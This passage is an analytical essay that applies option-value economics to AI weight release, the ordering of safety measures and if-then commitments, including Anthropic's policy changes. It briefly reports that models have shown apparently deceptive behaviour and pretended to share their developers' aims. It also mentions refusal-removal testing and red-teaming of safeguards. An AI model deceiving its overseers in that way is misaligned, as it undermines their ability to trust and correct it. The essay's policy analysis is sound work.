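The first term is what the planner gets on average by learning the values and then choosing the better use, and the second is what the planner gets by choosing the use with the better average before learning them. The difference is the quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before anyone has to make it. It is never negative, since information can't make the planner's choice worse on average, and it matters even to a planner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about averages.

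Guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the conditions for adjusting a cost-benefit analysis for quasi-option value. The future must be uncertain, at least one choice must be irreversible, and there must be a chance to learn more. If the planner would learn nothing by waiting, there is no quasi-option value.

### Waiting to invest

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to companies. Fisher describes their example of a firm that could build a factory to make one widget a year forever. Say the factory costs $1,000 and a widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there permanently. At a 10% discount rate, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building it now has an expected profit of $100.

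If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price rises, and will then make a profit of $650. If the price falls, it won't build and will lose nothing. Its average profit from waiting is $325, or about $295 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average and waiting means losing a year's sales.

Dixit and Pindyck compare the firm's position to owning a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule, which is to invest only when the cost of delay exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

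### Publishing a model's weights

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The numbers in this example are invented and measure value to society as a whole. An open model is worth 10 per period if it is safe, because many people can adapt it, and a closed service is worth 6. There is a 20% chance that a danger becomes known in the second period, which would make an open model worth −25 in that period.

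| Choice | Period one | Period two if safe (80%) | Period two if dangerous (20%) | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 10 | −25 | 13 |
| Stay closed for good | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Wait, then decide | 6 | 10 | 6 | 15.2 |

A developer that compares only releasing now with never releasing would choose to release now. Waiting is better than either because the developer can then publish the model if it is safe and keep it closed if it isn't (last row).

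A developer that knows the answer in period two gets 9.2 on average in that period. Without the answer, it would do best to stay closed and get 6, since an open model would be worth only 3 on average. The quasi-option value is the difference between 9.2 and 6, which is 3.2.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes the quasi-option value from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, although Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent. The quasi-option value measures what learning adds once the developer has decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much the developer gains from being able to wait at all. Here Dixit and Pindyck's value is 15.2 − 13 = 2.2, because a developer that could not wait would release the model and get 13.

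Bernanke's rule gives the same 2.2 more directly. Waiting gives up 4 in the first period, the difference in value between an open model and a closed one. In the dangerous case it saves 31, the difference between 6 and −25. A 20% chance of saving 31 is worth 6.2, which is 2.2 more than waiting gives up. If the chance of danger fell below about 13%, waiting would no longer be worthwhile unless the possible harm were larger. At a 1% chance, the harm would have to be at least 394, about 40 times what a safe open model is worth per period.

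A developer may also bear only part of the harm, as liability law often allows. If it received all the benefits but paid for less than 14 of the 25 in harm, releasing immediately would be better for the developer than waiting, but still worse for society.

### When someone else may release first

So far, one developer has controlled whether the capability spreads. Now let *q* be the chance that someone else releases an equal model by period two. If the capability turns out to be dangerous, that release causes the same −25 whatever the first developer does. Waiting then prevents the harm only if nobody else has released such a model, so its average value is

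15.2 − 6.2*q*

Releasing now is still worth 13. Waiting therefore loses to release once *q* exceeds 2.2/6.2, or about 0.35.

| Chance that someone else releases (*q*) | Release now | Wait, then decide | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.35 | 13 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 12.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 13 | 9.0 | 0 |

The last column shows why the quasi-option value alone is a poor guide. It is still 3.2 when waiting stops being worthwhile, and begins to fall only when *q* passes about 0.48. Up to that point, a rival's release reduces a waiting developer's payoff by the same amount whether or not the developer learns anything, so raising *q* lowers the value of having stayed closed but not the quasi-option value.

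If an equal release is certain, a developer that waits gives up 4 in the first period and prevents nothing. A developer whose closed model is no better at building exploits than GLM-5.3 is now roughly in this position. For a model well ahead of anything people can download, *q* may be much lower, so the same company could reasonably publish an old model and keep its newest one closed.

How long a developer should wait depends on how fast rivals are catching up. If an equal release comes at a random time, six months away on average, its probability *q* passes 0.35 after about 2.6 months. With these payoffs, waiting makes sense only if the developer can find out before then whether the model is dangerous. A year of testing would take too long, because the chance of an equal release by then would be about 86%.

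The example probably slightly understates the value of waiting when *q* is high, because it assumes that a second dangerous release adds no harm to the first. But a second model might be easier to run or have weaker refusals, in which case keeping it closed would still prevent some harm.

### When one developer influences another

The calculation also assumes that the first developer's choice does not change *q*. If others would copy its restraint, the calculation should use the lower chance of release that applies when the developer waits. Suppose *q* is 0.5 now but would fall to 0.3 if a leading developer kept its model closed. Waiting would then be worth 13.3 instead of 12.1, which is more than releasing is worth. Waiting may instead raise *q*, and so be worth less, if a company that withholds its weights leaves customers for whoever publishes first.

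When two developers are in the same position, each does best by copying the other. If both wait, the payoff is 15.2. If one expects the other to release, its payoff is 13 if it also releases and 9 if it waits. Two well-meaning companies could therefore both publish only because each expects the other to. A credible agreement to wait would help both, and neither would want to break it as long as it cared about the harm to everyone. A developer that bears little of the harm would have a reason to break it, so someone would have to enforce the agreement.

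Agreement gets harder as the number of capable developers grows. If each of five possible rivals independently has a 9% chance of releasing, the probability *q* that at least one does is above 0.35. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, except that here the other groups also have less reason to hold back because they expect someone to publish.

### Does the prospect of more information always favour caution?

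When an irreversible choice is all or nothing, someone who would wait while expecting little information would also wait while expecting more, as the economist Larry Epstein proves in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). Publishing a particular set of weights is close to all or nothing, so the result fits the release example well.

Many other decisions are about how much to do. Epstein finds that some of these still call for caution. A planner who can turn farmland into highways, but not highways into farmland, should pave less now if better information is coming. In other cases the answer can go either way, as when a person divides a fixed sum between three periods and doesn't yet know how well savings will do in the last one. Money spent now cannot be saved later, but expecting better information can still be a reason to spend more now.

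But better information also lets that person invest more wisely, so they expect to be better off later and have less need to save. The net effect depends on their relative risk aversion, which in this model also reflects how much they dislike uneven spending. The prospect of information leads them to save more if their relative risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it equals 1.

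Epstein's example of a firm is closer to the problem of building defences. The firm must order its machines before it hires workers, and it gets better information about the price of its product in between. Expecting that information can lead it to order more machines or fewer, depending on its technology. Similarly, improving forecasts don't settle how large a mask factory a government should build now. It might build a larger one because it expects good warning of when to run extra shifts, or a smaller one because good warning would let it avoid waste.

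Later work reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) confirms that some conclusions change when land can be partly developed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, though not when people are unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

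### Rules that are hard to undo

A restriction can itself be hard to reverse. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a policy may also require spending that nobody can recover, such as the cost of fitting filters to a coal power station, which is a reason to wait and see whether the policy is needed.

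In one of Pindyck's models, the damage from a pollutant changes unpredictably over time and the whole cost of the policy is unrecoverable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends acting when the damage reaches a certain level. The regulator should instead wait until the damage is γ/(γ − 1) times that level. If the damage has no upward or downward trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²)

where *r* is the discount rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the damage. With a discount rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the regulator should wait until the damage is twice as high as the ordinary test requires. With a volatility of 40%, it should be about 3.7 times as high.

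The regulator in Pindyck's model can still cut emissions after waiting, but a government that delays a rule on securing AI model weights may find that someone has already stolen them. Pindyck's model is therefore a better guide for durable measures such as a mask stockpile. Even there, less of the money is at risk than it seems, because masks would also help in a natural outbreak.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines the conflict between polluting less today and avoiding pollution-control equipment that may prove wasted. Pindyck summarises an earlier model by Kolstad in which faster learning is a reason to emit less now if the policy has no unrecoverable costs. If it has some, faster learning could be a reason to emit either less or more.

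Politics can also make policies harder to reverse. The economist Charles Sims lists political inflexibility alongside unrecoverable costs, and says the two together often matter more than irreversible environmental damage. This is a serious problem for supporters of AI restrictions, because the value of waiting depends on someone lifting the restriction if the model turns out to be safe.

The release example can include this problem. Let *z* be the chance that a restriction stays in place even after good news. Society then gets 6 instead of 10 in some of the safe cases, and waiting is worth

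15.2 − 6.2*q* − 3.2*z*

If nobody else can release an equal model, waiting is better until *z* reaches about 0.69. With a 20% chance that someone else will, the limit falls to 0.3. A restriction with a modest chance of becoming permanent can therefore be a mistake even if a temporary one would be worthwhile.

The US lifted its restriction on the H20 chip after three months, while its limits on encryption software lasted for years. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it should have a lower *z*. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* gives some support for temporary measures, since it finds that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. But an expiry date is risky if a rule protects something that people can't recover, because legislators might let the rule lapse just before it is needed.

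Unknown thresholds strengthen the case for acting early. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, discusses "tipping points", where a little more pollution suddenly does far more damage. He thinks policy should lean towards earlier and stronger action when nobody knows where the threshold is, though he offers no formula for how much earlier or stronger. AI may have similar thresholds, since dangerous capabilities can appear abruptly as performance improves.

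### Learning that needs a release

Waiting is useful only if people learn something while they still have a choice. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they often learn too late, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

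In the release example, the extreme case of the dilemma is a closed model that reveals nothing about the danger. A developer that waited would reach period two knowing no more than before. Its best choice would be to stay closed, for a total of 12, which is worse than releasing immediately. If tests on the closed model have a chance *r* of detecting a real danger and never raise a false alarm, waiting and publishing whenever the tests find nothing is worth

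9 + 6.2*r*

when nobody else can release an equal model. This beats immediate release only if the tests would catch more than about 65% of dangers. Better tests therefore make restraint more valuable, while restraint without testing may achieve nothing.

Developers can learn a lot about a model before they publish it. They can remove its refusals, as Anthropic did with a copy of GLM-5.3, and see what it will then do. They can also watch what customers try to do with a closed version. It is harder to predict how many people would misuse a downloaded copy, what tools they would build around it, or how much defenders would gain. For example, Z.ai's internal tests might never have shown that GLM-5.2 would help Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

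A developer can get some of this information by publishing a weaker model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It can't undo that release either, but less is at stake. The developer can also learn from other companies' releases. Anyone thinking of publishing a model like GLM-5.3 in August 2026 could have studied how criminals had used GLM-5.2 since June.

Neither method works well for rare catastrophes, because a few years without one are weak evidence about the risk. For biology, almost all the useful information would have to come from laboratory tests and studies of how much a model helps novices. If nobody does this research, holding back a model will provide little of the information that would make the delay valuable.

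Collingridge advised favoring technologies and policies that people can still correct after they are in wide use. Closed services fit this advice better than published weights. But a country whose hospitals and companies all depend on two or three closed models might find that arrangement hard to undo too.

### Irreversible harm and catastrophe

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) applies option theory to regulation. He thinks that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. In the release example, society gives up a benefit of 4 by keeping the model closed in the first period. The option is worth 6.2 if nobody else can release an equal model, and 3.1 if there is an even chance that someone will, so keeping the model closed is sensible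 only in the first case.

Critics of restriction can point out that lost benefits are irreversible too. If an open model would have helped researchers find a treatment a year earlier, patients who die during that year can't benefit from it later. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, accepts that every loss is irreversible in this sense, because time only moves forward. He distinguishes two narrower meanings, one about keeping future choices open and the other about losses that are unique in kind.

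The example already includes the lost year in the 4, so adding it as an irreversible harm would count it twice. The 4 may be too low, though, if the model would have saved many lives. The second meaning is harder to put into the calculation, because people can disagree about whether any number represents the deaths from a pandemic, and a different number can reverse the result.

Sunstein also proposes a principle for catastrophes, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst case. This principle still applies after the option has lost its value. If someone else is almost certain to publish an equally dangerous model, keeping one developer's weights closed does little to prevent a catastrophe, so regulators need precautions that work after that model is released, such as masks and clean air.

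## What should be done first when the arrival date is unknown?

A government or company usually has too few people to build all its safety measures at once. Which one should come first depends mostly on what would make each measure lose its value and how long it takes to build. Quasi-option value is a reason to keep choices open, but it doesn't determine the order.

| Measure | What ends its value | How it ends | Do new models renew it? | Lead time |
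|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a closed model | An equal model that anyone can download | Abruptly | Yes, if the new model is ahead | Months |
| Security for model weights | Theft, or an equal download | Abruptly | Yes | About 1 year for urgent measures, perhaps 5 for the strongest |
| Early access for defenders | An equal download, though repairs last | Abruptly | Yes | Weeks to months |
| Chip export controls | Stockpiling, smuggling and cheaper training | Abruptly for chips already bought, otherwise gradually | Yes, for frontier targets | Up to 4 months after the announcement |
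| Training-compute thresholds | Cheaper training | Gradually | Only if the threshold follows the frontier | The time it takes to pass a law |
| Withholding a finding | Publication or rediscovery | Abruptly | No | None |
| Screening of DNA orders | Disguised orders and unlocked benchtop machines | Gradually | No, it needs updates | About 1 year under the new US policy |
| Masks | Nothing linked to diffusion | Does not apply | Not needed | About 2.5 years for a large stockpile |
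| Vaccines | A virus altered to evade them | Abruptly | No | 11 months at the fastest |
| Liability law | For deterrence, publication of the weights; for compensation, nothing | Abruptly | Yes, for the next release | Over 2 years for the EU directive |

Apart from the strongest weight security, the measures in the table that take longest to build still help after diffusion, so people are most tempted to postpone them.

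### The start-by rule

If everyone knew when a dangerous capability would arrive, people would have to begin each measure no later than

latest start = arrival date − lead time

If a government needs 30 months to build a mask stockpile and knows that the capability will spread in 24 months, it should have started six months ago.

Which arrival date matters depends on the measure. Masks must be ready by the time the capability spreads to many people. Weight security must be ready by the time a developer finishes training the first model with the capability. For hacking, that has recently been at least four to seven months earlier.

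In practice, planners have only a forecast, with a range of possible dates. Planning for the median date leaves an even chance of finishing late. How much earlier they should aim depends on the costs. Suppose a finished measure costs *c* for each month it stands idle, and each month of exposure without it costs *u*. Let *F* be the chance that the capability has spread by the planned completion date. Finishing a month later saves *c* if the capability is still scarce, but costs *u* if it has spread. The best date is the one at which these balance:

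(1 − *F*) × *c* = *F* × *u*

*F* = *c* / (*c* + *u*)

If a month of exposure is nine times as bad as a month of idleness, *F* is 10%, so the planners should aim for the 10th percentile of the forecast. If it is 99 times as bad, they should aim for the 1st percentile. They should aim for the median only if the two are equally bad.

Planning for an early arrival instead of the median one can change the start date a great deal. Suppose the capability has the same chance of spreading every month and the average wait is 24 months. The median wait is 16.6 months, but there is a 10% chance that the capability spreads within 2.5 months. If a measure takes a year to build, a team planning for the median could wait 4.6 months before starting. To be ready by the 10th percentile, the team would have had to start 9.5 months ago, so it should start today.

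### How uncertain the dates are

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) reports that some people thought a model able to advise on making weapons of mass destruction could appear imminently, while others expected it to take a very long time or never happen. In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a "reasonable probability" of crossing its next major thresholds, which concern weapons and automated AI research, within two years. He gave no percentage, so nobody can calculate an early percentile for the arrival date from his statement.

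OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for this capability had already begun and that people should start preparing. In November 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist was still saying that models would "soon" be able to do biological harm. Anyone who waited for a firmer date would have lost more than a year and a half of preparation.

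The time between a capability's first appearance and its spread is uncertain too. Anthropic predicted that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 became downloadable 87 days after that prediction. A defender who had planned for the six-month date would have been about three months late.

Part of the reason may be that Anthropic was forecasting what many companies would do, whereas one release is enough to end scarcity. If five developers would each take 24 months on average to release a model, and each has an independent, constant monthly chance of doing so, the first release comes after 4.8 months on average. Defenders should therefore plan around when the first developer might release a model, not when a typical one will.

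### One team and two measures

Suppose one team has to build two measures, one after the other. The expiring measure takes 6 months to build and is then worth 10 a month until the capability spreads. The durable measure takes 12 months to build, and every month without it after the capability spreads causes a loss of *L*. The chance that the capability spreads is the same every month, and the average wait is *m* months.

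The chance that the capability is still scarce after *t* months is exp(−*t*/*m*), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. With a constant monthly chance, a team that finishes while the capability is still scarce can expect another *m* months before it spreads. An expiring measure finished in month *a* is therefore useful for an average of

*m* × exp(−*a*/*m*)

months. If the team finishes the durable measure in month *b*, people go without it after diffusion for an average of

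*b* − *m* × (1 − exp(−*b*/*m*))

months. The part after the minus sign is the average number of months before *b* in which the capability is still scarce.

If the team starts with the expiring measure, it finishes that in month 6 and the durable one in month 18. If it starts with the durable measure, it finishes that in month 12 and the expiring one in month 18.

| Average wait | Built first | Months of use from the expiring measure | Months unprotected after diffusion |
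|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Expiring | 18.69 | 5.34 |
| 24 months | Durable | 11.34 | 2.56 |
| 6 months | Expiring | 2.21 | 12.30 |
| 6 months | Durable | 0.30 | 6.81 |

When the average wait is 24 months, building the expiring measure first gains 7.35 months of use, worth 73.5, but adds 2.78 unprotected months, for a loss of 2.78 × *L*. The expiring measure should go first only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means *L* must be below 73.5/2.78, or about 26.

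When the average wait is 6 months, doing the expiring measure first adds only 1.91 months of use, worth 19.1, and 5.49 unprotected months. The limit for *L* falls to 19.1/5.49, or about 3.5.

So if *L* is 10, the team should build the expiring measure first when it expects a long wait and the durable one first when it expects a short wait, even though people often treat an approaching deadline as a reason to hurry the expiring measure. With a six-month average wait, there is a 63% chance that the capability spreads before the team can finish the expiring measure. Even if the team finishes in time, that measure will probably not last long, whereas people will almost certainly need the durable one soon.

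### How the assumptions change the order

The most doubtful assumption is that the monthly chance of diffusion is constant, because a capability is more likely to spread soon after it appears at the frontier. If the team knew that diffusion would come in month 24, it could finish both measures in time and should build the expiring one first, whatever *L* is. If the team knew it would come in month 5, the expiring measure would be worthless and the team should build the durable one first. If the team knew it would come in month 12, the limit for *L* would be 10.

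The example also assumes that the expiring measure permanently loses its value after diffusion. Weight security can regain its value, because the same locked-down servers can protect the next model. If new models renewed that value without interruption, finishing weight security a year earlier would always be worth 120. The limit for *L* would rise to about 43 for an average wait of 24 months and about 22 for 6 months, so weight security should go first more often than a one-off measure.

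The calculation also assumes that neither measure affects when the capability spreads, and that the durable measure does nothing before then. Preventing a theft may delay the spread, which is another reason to build weight security early. But masks would help in a natural outbreak even before any AI capability had spread, and that favors starting with them.

A second team removes the need to choose, because one team can finish the expiring measure in month 6 while the other finishes the durable one in month 12. If *L* is 10, the second team adds about 28 in value when the average wait is 24 months and about 19 when it is 6. Splitting one team in half is worse than having the whole team build the expiring measure first, because the expiring measure would be finished in month 12 and the durable one in month 18.

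A team may spend much of a durable measure's lead time waiting for a factory or a regulator. Suppose the team needs three months to order the equipment, and the supplier then needs nine months to deliver it. If the team places the order first and builds the expiring measure while it waits, the expiring measure is finished in month 9 and the durable one is ready in month 12. With a 24-month average wait, ordering first is better whenever *L* is above about 8, compared with 26 in the original example. A team should therefore usually start with the slow steps that need little of its own time.

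### Skipping what will be too late, and starting early on what is slow

When the arrival date is uncertain, the team should compare an expiring measure's expected value with its cost. These results suggest skipping an expiring measure that the team cannot finish in time, but that rule applies when the date is certain. For example, if the average wait is 24 months, an expiring measure that takes 18 months has a 47% chance of being ready in time. It will probably be late, but it is still worth 113 on average because it may last a long time if it is ready. If the average wait is 6 months, the same measure is worth only 3, so the team should skip it unless it is almost free.

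Anthropic faced a choice like this. Karnofsky understood its old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once its models crossed the next thresholds. He saw no plausible way to build that protection within two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The protection would come too late for the first such model but could still cover later ones, so abandoning the work would be a mistake. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company still aims to start ambitious security research projects, though it no longer promises to finish them by a particular threshold.

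Starting early on slow defences works better for general measures than for specific ones. A government that buys masks too early mainly pays for storage and replacement, but a vaccine against one virus may be useless if an attacker chooses another. Early choices can also be wrong. Karnofsky once urged companies to concentrate on securing model weights, and now worries that this led Anthropic to neglect many small, ordinary security improvements. When nobody knows which specific measure they will need, it makes sense to begin with steps that are cheap and easy to change.

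### Preparing laws and contracts in advance

Much of the lead time can pass before anyone builds anything, because officials first have to agree on what they want, find the money, write the rules and negotiate with suppliers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that "policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.

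Suppose a mask stockpile takes 36 months: six for specifications and funding, six for contracts, and 24 for manufacturing. A government that finishes the first 12 months of work in advance can wait a year longer before deciding to order the masks and still have them by the same date. It could also agree on the price and quantities with a manufacturer and pay a small fee to keep a production line available. If the forecast changes, the government loses the fee and some staff time but avoids paying for 24 months of production.

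A legal power that already exists can shorten the lead time even more. In June 2026, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users, without waiting for a new law. But the order gave no details of the danger, and it led the company to cut off defenders as well. A law prepared in advance should therefore specify what evidence officials need and how a company can challenge their decision.

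Companies' voluntary policies can serve as early drafts of such laws. Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks similar to the one Anthropic published in September 2023. Those frameworks helped form the basis for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI rules. Legislators could start from practices that companies had already tried, though they also inherited any gaps in them.

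Preparing a response in advance works only if the time between the trigger and diffusion is at least as long as the remaining work takes. If open-weight models match a new closed model after four months, a government that acts when the closed model appears can complete only measures that need four more months or less. If the masks take 24 months to manufacture, it would have to start 20 months before the closed model appeared, so it would need an earlier trigger, such as a model's results on simpler laboratory tasks.

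### How if-then commitments work

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain capability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. The Carnegie Endowment paper gives the example of a model that could guide someone to a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release the model only in ways that would reliably prevent determined users from getting this help. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it could do neither, it should not even keep the model.

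People can support such a promise even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can also expect protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive are agreeing to little more than testing. A company can also use its own forecasts to work out when to start preparing, as in the start-by rule. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve this kind of preparation.

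The most direct test of whether a model has reached the trigger, asking novices to make a real weapon with its help, would be far too dangerous. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to carry out similar laboratory steps with a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive. Most often, they ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from dangerous, but one that does well may still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. A developer can allow for this uncertainty by acting when the tests suggest that the capability is close.

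A trigger early enough to leave time for preparation may come long before there is enough evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act. Anthropic, for example, activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation the "grey zone".

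The commitment still changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky believes that without it the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized better classifiers, and many departments and the outside companies that host Anthropic's models had to cooperate to deploy them. He considers the effect on security mixed, partly because staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 was meant to stop sophisticated employees from stealing the weights. He is also unsure whether the jailbreak work was worth the effort. He helped design the policy and works for Anthropic, so his account is informed but not independent.

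*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* is more critical of how people respond to triggers. It argues that a commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI showed apparently deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. But nobody made that commitment in 2020, and behaviour that poses little danger could meet a trigger as loose as "apparently deceptive". The argument is therefore better evidence that people get used to warning signs than that written commitments fail.

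### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed this language. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, but it now recommends that the whole industry adopt protection at RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop most ordinary state operations. Anthropic itself will adopt such stronger protections only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

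Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. Its old policy had already allowed for this. An early version made a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, and a later one let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think the pledge still mattered, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

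The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced it to pause. How long such a pause lasts depends on the start-by rule. If the protections take longer to build than the capability takes to arrive, the pause is

lead time − time until arrival

RAND's rough estimate is that its highest security level, which protects against states, takes five years to reach. If a model reaches the threshold in two years, the company would have to stop for three years to keep its commitment. Few companies would do that while their competitors continued. The ASL-3 commitment was easier to keep because Anthropic had started work before a model needed the protections. An if-then commitment is therefore most credible when the company can finish the required work before the trigger or soon after it.

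Zvi Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, and the company did revise it several times, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. Both views have merit, since the old pledge was probably too burdensome to keep, but replacing it has left outsiders with less to hold the company to.

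The new policy also specifies protections only for the next capability level, while the old one specified them two levels ahead. Anthropic considered the longer list too rigid. But planning one level ahead may not leave enough time for measures that are slow to put in place, and a security team could have used even a rough description of what it would need later.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes regular reports on risk and a list of dated safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways round its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company set the goal on 19 February and reported completing it, by its own assessment, on 6 October, almost three months early. Still, the work took about seven and a half months, longer than open-weight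 models have recently taken to catch up on hacking. A team that started such a project only when a new capability appeared might finish after the capability had spread.

### What a delay is worth

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down, although its policy no longer implied that it would. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. Scripps News's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January. Amodei announced the six-week delay on 30 November and said that no safety incident had prompted it.

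A delay helps only as much as the preparation done during it, so how those six weeks are used matters more than how long the delay lasts. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow. Anthropic is also setting up new computing systems to protect its weights. These systems will be more useful if they are ready before the next model exists, so even a short delay to training can help.

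But six weeks is less than a fifth of the time Anthropic needed to build its system for testing safeguards. The delay can help staff finish work already under way, but it is too short for most new projects. It also does little to postpone the spread of a capability if another developer would have reached it first.

Amodei wants a law that would apply to every frontier developer. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or release of a model that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. He does not propose specific thresholds, so legislators could pass the law before anyone knows what they should be, but companies could not plan for them until the agency had set them.

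Amodei also proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to build its successors, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so other developers and governments cannot count on them when deciding how early to start preparing.
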